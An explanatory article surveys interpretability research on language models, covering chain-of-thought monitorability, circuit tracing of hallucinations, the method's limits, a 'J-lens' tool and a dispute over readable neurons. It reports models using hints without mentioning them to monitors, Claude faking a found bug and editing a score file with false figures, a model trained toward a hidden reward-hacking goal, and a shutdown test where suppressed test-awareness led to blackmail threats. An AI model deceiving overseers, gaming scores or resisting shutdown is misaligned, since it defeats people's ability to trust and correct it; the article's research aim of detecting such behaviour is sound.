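In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured whether a person could follow a model's working and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the same output. They did not try to determine what caused the answer. Several leading models scored highly on both criteria. These properties are useful to a monitor, but they can't show whether the working is faithful. Claude's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would presumably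 score well too, because anyone can follow it and it leads to 95. Emmons and colleagues say their measure should complement, not replace, tests on models that try to evade a monitor.

Even without deliberate evasion, a model can leave out a hint it used, because training can teach it to exploit hints without teaching it to mention them. Young cites a further result from Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made models use such shortcuts more, yet the models mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. Together with the cases in Heaven's feature, this suggests that signs of cheating in a model's notes are good grounds for stepping in, but their absence is weak grounds for assuming that nothing is wrong.

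### When Claude answers without knowing

False explanations and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, are both hard to spot because they read as if they were true. Fortune (2025), also reporting on Anthropic's research, noted that nobody can easily predict when a model will hallucinate. Alongside the findings on rhymes and arithmetic, Heaven listed one that partly explains when Claude does.

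A model that has only learned to predict text will guess a sport when given a sentence about which sport somebody plays, because such sentences normally end with one. When the researchers ran Claude without its usual chat format and gave it such a sentence about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it continued the sentence with "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format appears to switch these on for any question, so Claude declines by default. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named seemingly random sports, including chess.

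The override can also happen by mistake, without the researchers intervening. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Claude seems to have recognised the name, which was enough to weaken its default of declining to answer, even though it could not recall a paper. Once it began to answer, a well-known paper in Karpathy's field was a reasonable guess. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined, as it had when they asked about a less famous author, Josh Batson.

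This is a persuasive account of one kind of hallucination, but the experiments behind it were less clean than those on addition. Lindsey and colleagues had to set features far above their natural strength to get interesting effects, which leaves some doubt about how much the features affect Claude's behavior at ordinary levels. Some interventions also failed. Turning on the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan should have made Claude decline to name his sport, if unfamiliar names trigger the refusal, but it did not. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

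## How much of the model the method reveals

The gaps in the hallucination study are typical of circuit tracing. Heaven reported several limits of the method in March 2025, citing Batson for most of them. Researchers may be seeing only a few percent of what goes on inside Claude, and the method distorts some of what they do see. Tracing even a short prompt takes hours. Anthropic had examined only ten behaviours, one of them in a variant of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The method also does not explain how the structures it finds formed during training.

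The "few percent" is an estimate, not a measurement. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They are slightly more optimistic about the time required, writing that a trained person can spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within an hour or two, though testing it can take longer.

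### The prompts that worked

Heaven's article omits the method's success rate, which matters at least as much. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from among these successes. They call the cases "existence proofs". Each is evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular example, and the researchers make no claim about how often it operates elsewhere. They also judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, so a stricter standard might give a lower figure.

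Lindsey and colleagues call their sample biased, and their list of the method's failures suggests how. The method does badly with long prompts, long chains of internal steps, obscure names, and answers in which no single token is decisive. It is also bad at explaining why Claude did *not* do something, because the graphs normally show only active features. To find the circuit for declining to answer, the researchers needed a suitable pair of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, to compare.

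The case studies favour short, familiar tasks that depend on one word, and the rest of Claude's behaviour may be less simple. Even in the Dallas example, the graph contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the route through "Texas", so Claude was using a shortcut and reasoning in two steps at the same time.

### Missing steps and doubtful labels

Because circuit tracing copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, it can miss the central step of a task, as it did in the "opposite of small" example. In a starker case from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly picked B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", which does not explain how Claude knew the date. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark correct answers,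 but they still had to guess at much of the mechanism. They say the failure to explain attention patterns makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many other cases.

The method's copy of the MLP layers is also imperfect, with an error of about 22 percent for Haiku, the model people actually used, compared with 11.5 percent for the small test model. In one representative graph, only 61 percent of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt. The rest began at error nodes, whose causes nobody can trace. When the researchers gave Claude a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not see what in the request had prompted Claude to refuse.

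Some of the distortion comes from the labels. When Ameisen and colleagues relied on sample passages alone, they mistook the 6-and-9 feature in the addition study for one that represents sums ending in 5. They corrected the mistake by plotting the feature's response to every sum. A subject such as refusals has no complete set of cases to plot, and they expect the errors there to be worse.

Features can also be narrower than the concepts people want to find. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to become narrower as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder captures more of the model but splits it into pieces that are harder to recognise.

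### Clones and originals

In January 2026 Heaven reported a more basic objection from Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team for interpreting language models. Nanda objects that Anthropic is learning about clone models rather than the models people use.

Heaven's feature describes the clone as a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of features. The March 2025 papers instead used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the calculation in the MLP layers. This arguably makes the objection more pressing, because a network can get the same results as a calculation by a different method. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder that made no errors on its training text might have learned a different function and go wrong on unfamiliar text.

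Anthropic tests its graphs by intervening on the original model, but clamping the activations guarantees some of the agreement up to the chosen layer. The model's behavior can differ from the graph's predictions only after that layer. There, mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh the effect, or a chain of influences in the graph may not exist in Claude. The researchers also typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes the agreement look better than it would for a layer fixed in advance.

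Changes in Claude's answers are safer evidence, but most links in a graph are never tested this way, so Ameisen and colleagues also compared the copy with the original more broadly. They suppressed individual features in the original model and checked whether the features most dependent on them, according to the graph, changed the most. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match.

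The researchers then made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The differences grew over the following layers, and the size of the effects could be badly wrong. Larger transcoders reproduce the activations better, but they showed signs of being slightly less faithful on this test.

Nanda's objection is therefore strong against the graphs alone, and strongest against long chains of influence that nobody has tested. It is much weaker against the findings about "Texas" and "rabbit", where changing the features changed what Claude wrote.

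Heaven also raises the problem that reasoning models may produce too much detail to trace. Each graph explains one token, and a chain of thought can contain thousands. Lindsey and colleagues had not scaled their method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and in long answers they often could not tell which token mattered most.

### The J-space

By July 2026 Anthropic had a tool that does not require a trained copy. Heaven (2026), in *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts*, described what the company's researchers found when they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6, a version of its flagship model released that February. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and the activity it picks out the J-space. The J-lens lists words that the model is likely to say soon or that relate to what it is working on, though many of them never appear in its answer.

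*J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on the AI platform Hugging Face, sets out the calculation. An older tool, the logit lens, treats the activations in a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and reads off the likely next word. The J-lens first estimates what those activations will turn into:

word scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer. J is a table of numbers showing how, on average over many texts, a small change in those activations affects the final layer at the same token or a later one. The "norm" step rescales the result, and W turns it into a score for every token the model can write.

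This partly answers Nanda's objection, because h comes directly from the original model. J is still an approximation, because it describes the average text rather than the one Claude is reading.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) has an example much like the Dallas prompt. When researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in Claude's J-space before it answered 8. They replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and Claude answered 6.

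In Heaven's most striking example, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a bug in a large body of code. It failed, then decided to plant a bug and pretend to have found it. As it wrote that it would take "a completely different tactic", the words "panic" and "fake" began to appear repeatedly in its J-space. Heaven found this unnerving but described it as a "(very) sophisticated form of word association", since both words relate to failing at a task and making up an answer.

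That is a sensible reading of "panic", and the word is no evidence that Claude felt panic. But association alone does not explain the spider experiment, in which changing the hidden word changed the answer. Heaven describes no such experiment on "panic", so the word may have contributed to the decision or merely accompanied it. Swapping words does not always work. In a larger set of trials reported in *J-Space*, researchers swapped one concept for another, and Claude gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

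Heaven compares the J-lens to a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp. Anthropic reports that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, and that the lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. The tenth is a share of the variation in the activations, so it can't be compared with Batson's "few percent" to show progress. Tom McGrath, chief scientist at Goodfire, a startup that also builds tools for inspecting models, praised the work but told Heaven that the J-lens may not show everything present in a model. He said people would probably want more of a guarantee for auditing.

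In The Algorithm, Heaven called the J-space "a genuine discovery", but he saw it as one more step towards understanding the technology rather than something that would be useful by itself.

### What a clean result is worth

Lindsey and colleagues had made a similar point to McGrath's in the 2025 work. They hoped circuit tracing would eventually help to audit models for deception or hidden goals, but warned that the current method was very likely to miss the computation that mattered. Finding no problems with it, they wrote, would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

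A check that misses most dangerous goals gives only weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose a check finds a dangerous goal in a quarter of the models that have one and never raises a false alarm. If the chance of such a goal was 10 percent beforehand, a clean result lowers it only to about 7.7 percent.

Researchers can learn much more when the method does find something. Lindsey and colleagues examined a variant of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was toward poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the chat format. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability of the extra verse fell from about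 48 percent to about 12 percent. However, they knew about the hidden goal in advance and had trained the transcoder on documents that described the biases, so an auditor who did not know what to look for would have a harder job.

Anthropic has also applied the J-lens to a case from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance score, Claude edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false figures. Anyone checking the file could have found the edit without the lens. In the planted-bug case, Claude had written its plan in its chain of thought, where a monitor could have read it.

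The tool is more useful when a model's behaviour looks good. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude never resorted to blackmail, but Anthropic found the words "fake" and "fictional" in its J-space while it was reading the emails. When the researchers turned off patterns of this kind, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. A model may therefore pass a safety test partly because it recognises that it is being tested, and developers who looked only at its answers would not know.

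### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Circuit tracing replaces a model's neurons with features because researchers came to believe that the neurons were too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that this belief was mistaken in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that set off a dispute in October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire and previously helped develop ways of studying individual neurons at OpenAI.

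The best-known tangled neuron, in an image-recognition model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of "poles" (most likely a neuron's positive and negative activity taken separately) have one main function. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

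Cammarata attributes most of the remaining muddle to how neurons grow during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The result looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only the finished neuron. This bears on how the structures inside a model form, a question Heaven said circuit tracing leaves open.

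If Cammarata is right, researchers could trace circuits through the model's own neurons, and Nanda's objection to clones would no longer apply. Ameisen and colleagues say their method can run on neurons, but neurons did substantially worse than transcoders in their comparisons. Cammarata blames weak tools for some of the earlier pessimism about neurons, so better tools might change that result. Even if researchers could read the neurons, they would still not know why the model attends where it does.

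MIT Technology Review reported on the dispute on 19 October. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the replies it gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

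The 90 percent and 0.01 percent figures measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose job a person can name. Hilton estimates how much of a model's workings anyone understands, and a list of named neurons does not explain how they combine to produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that how much these combinations matter is an open question, and that some people have taken his claims too far. He also says that his percentages depend on what he counts as one job.

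The essay has also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Cammarata and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on modern language models, which should give other researchers firmer evidence to test than preliminary estimates.
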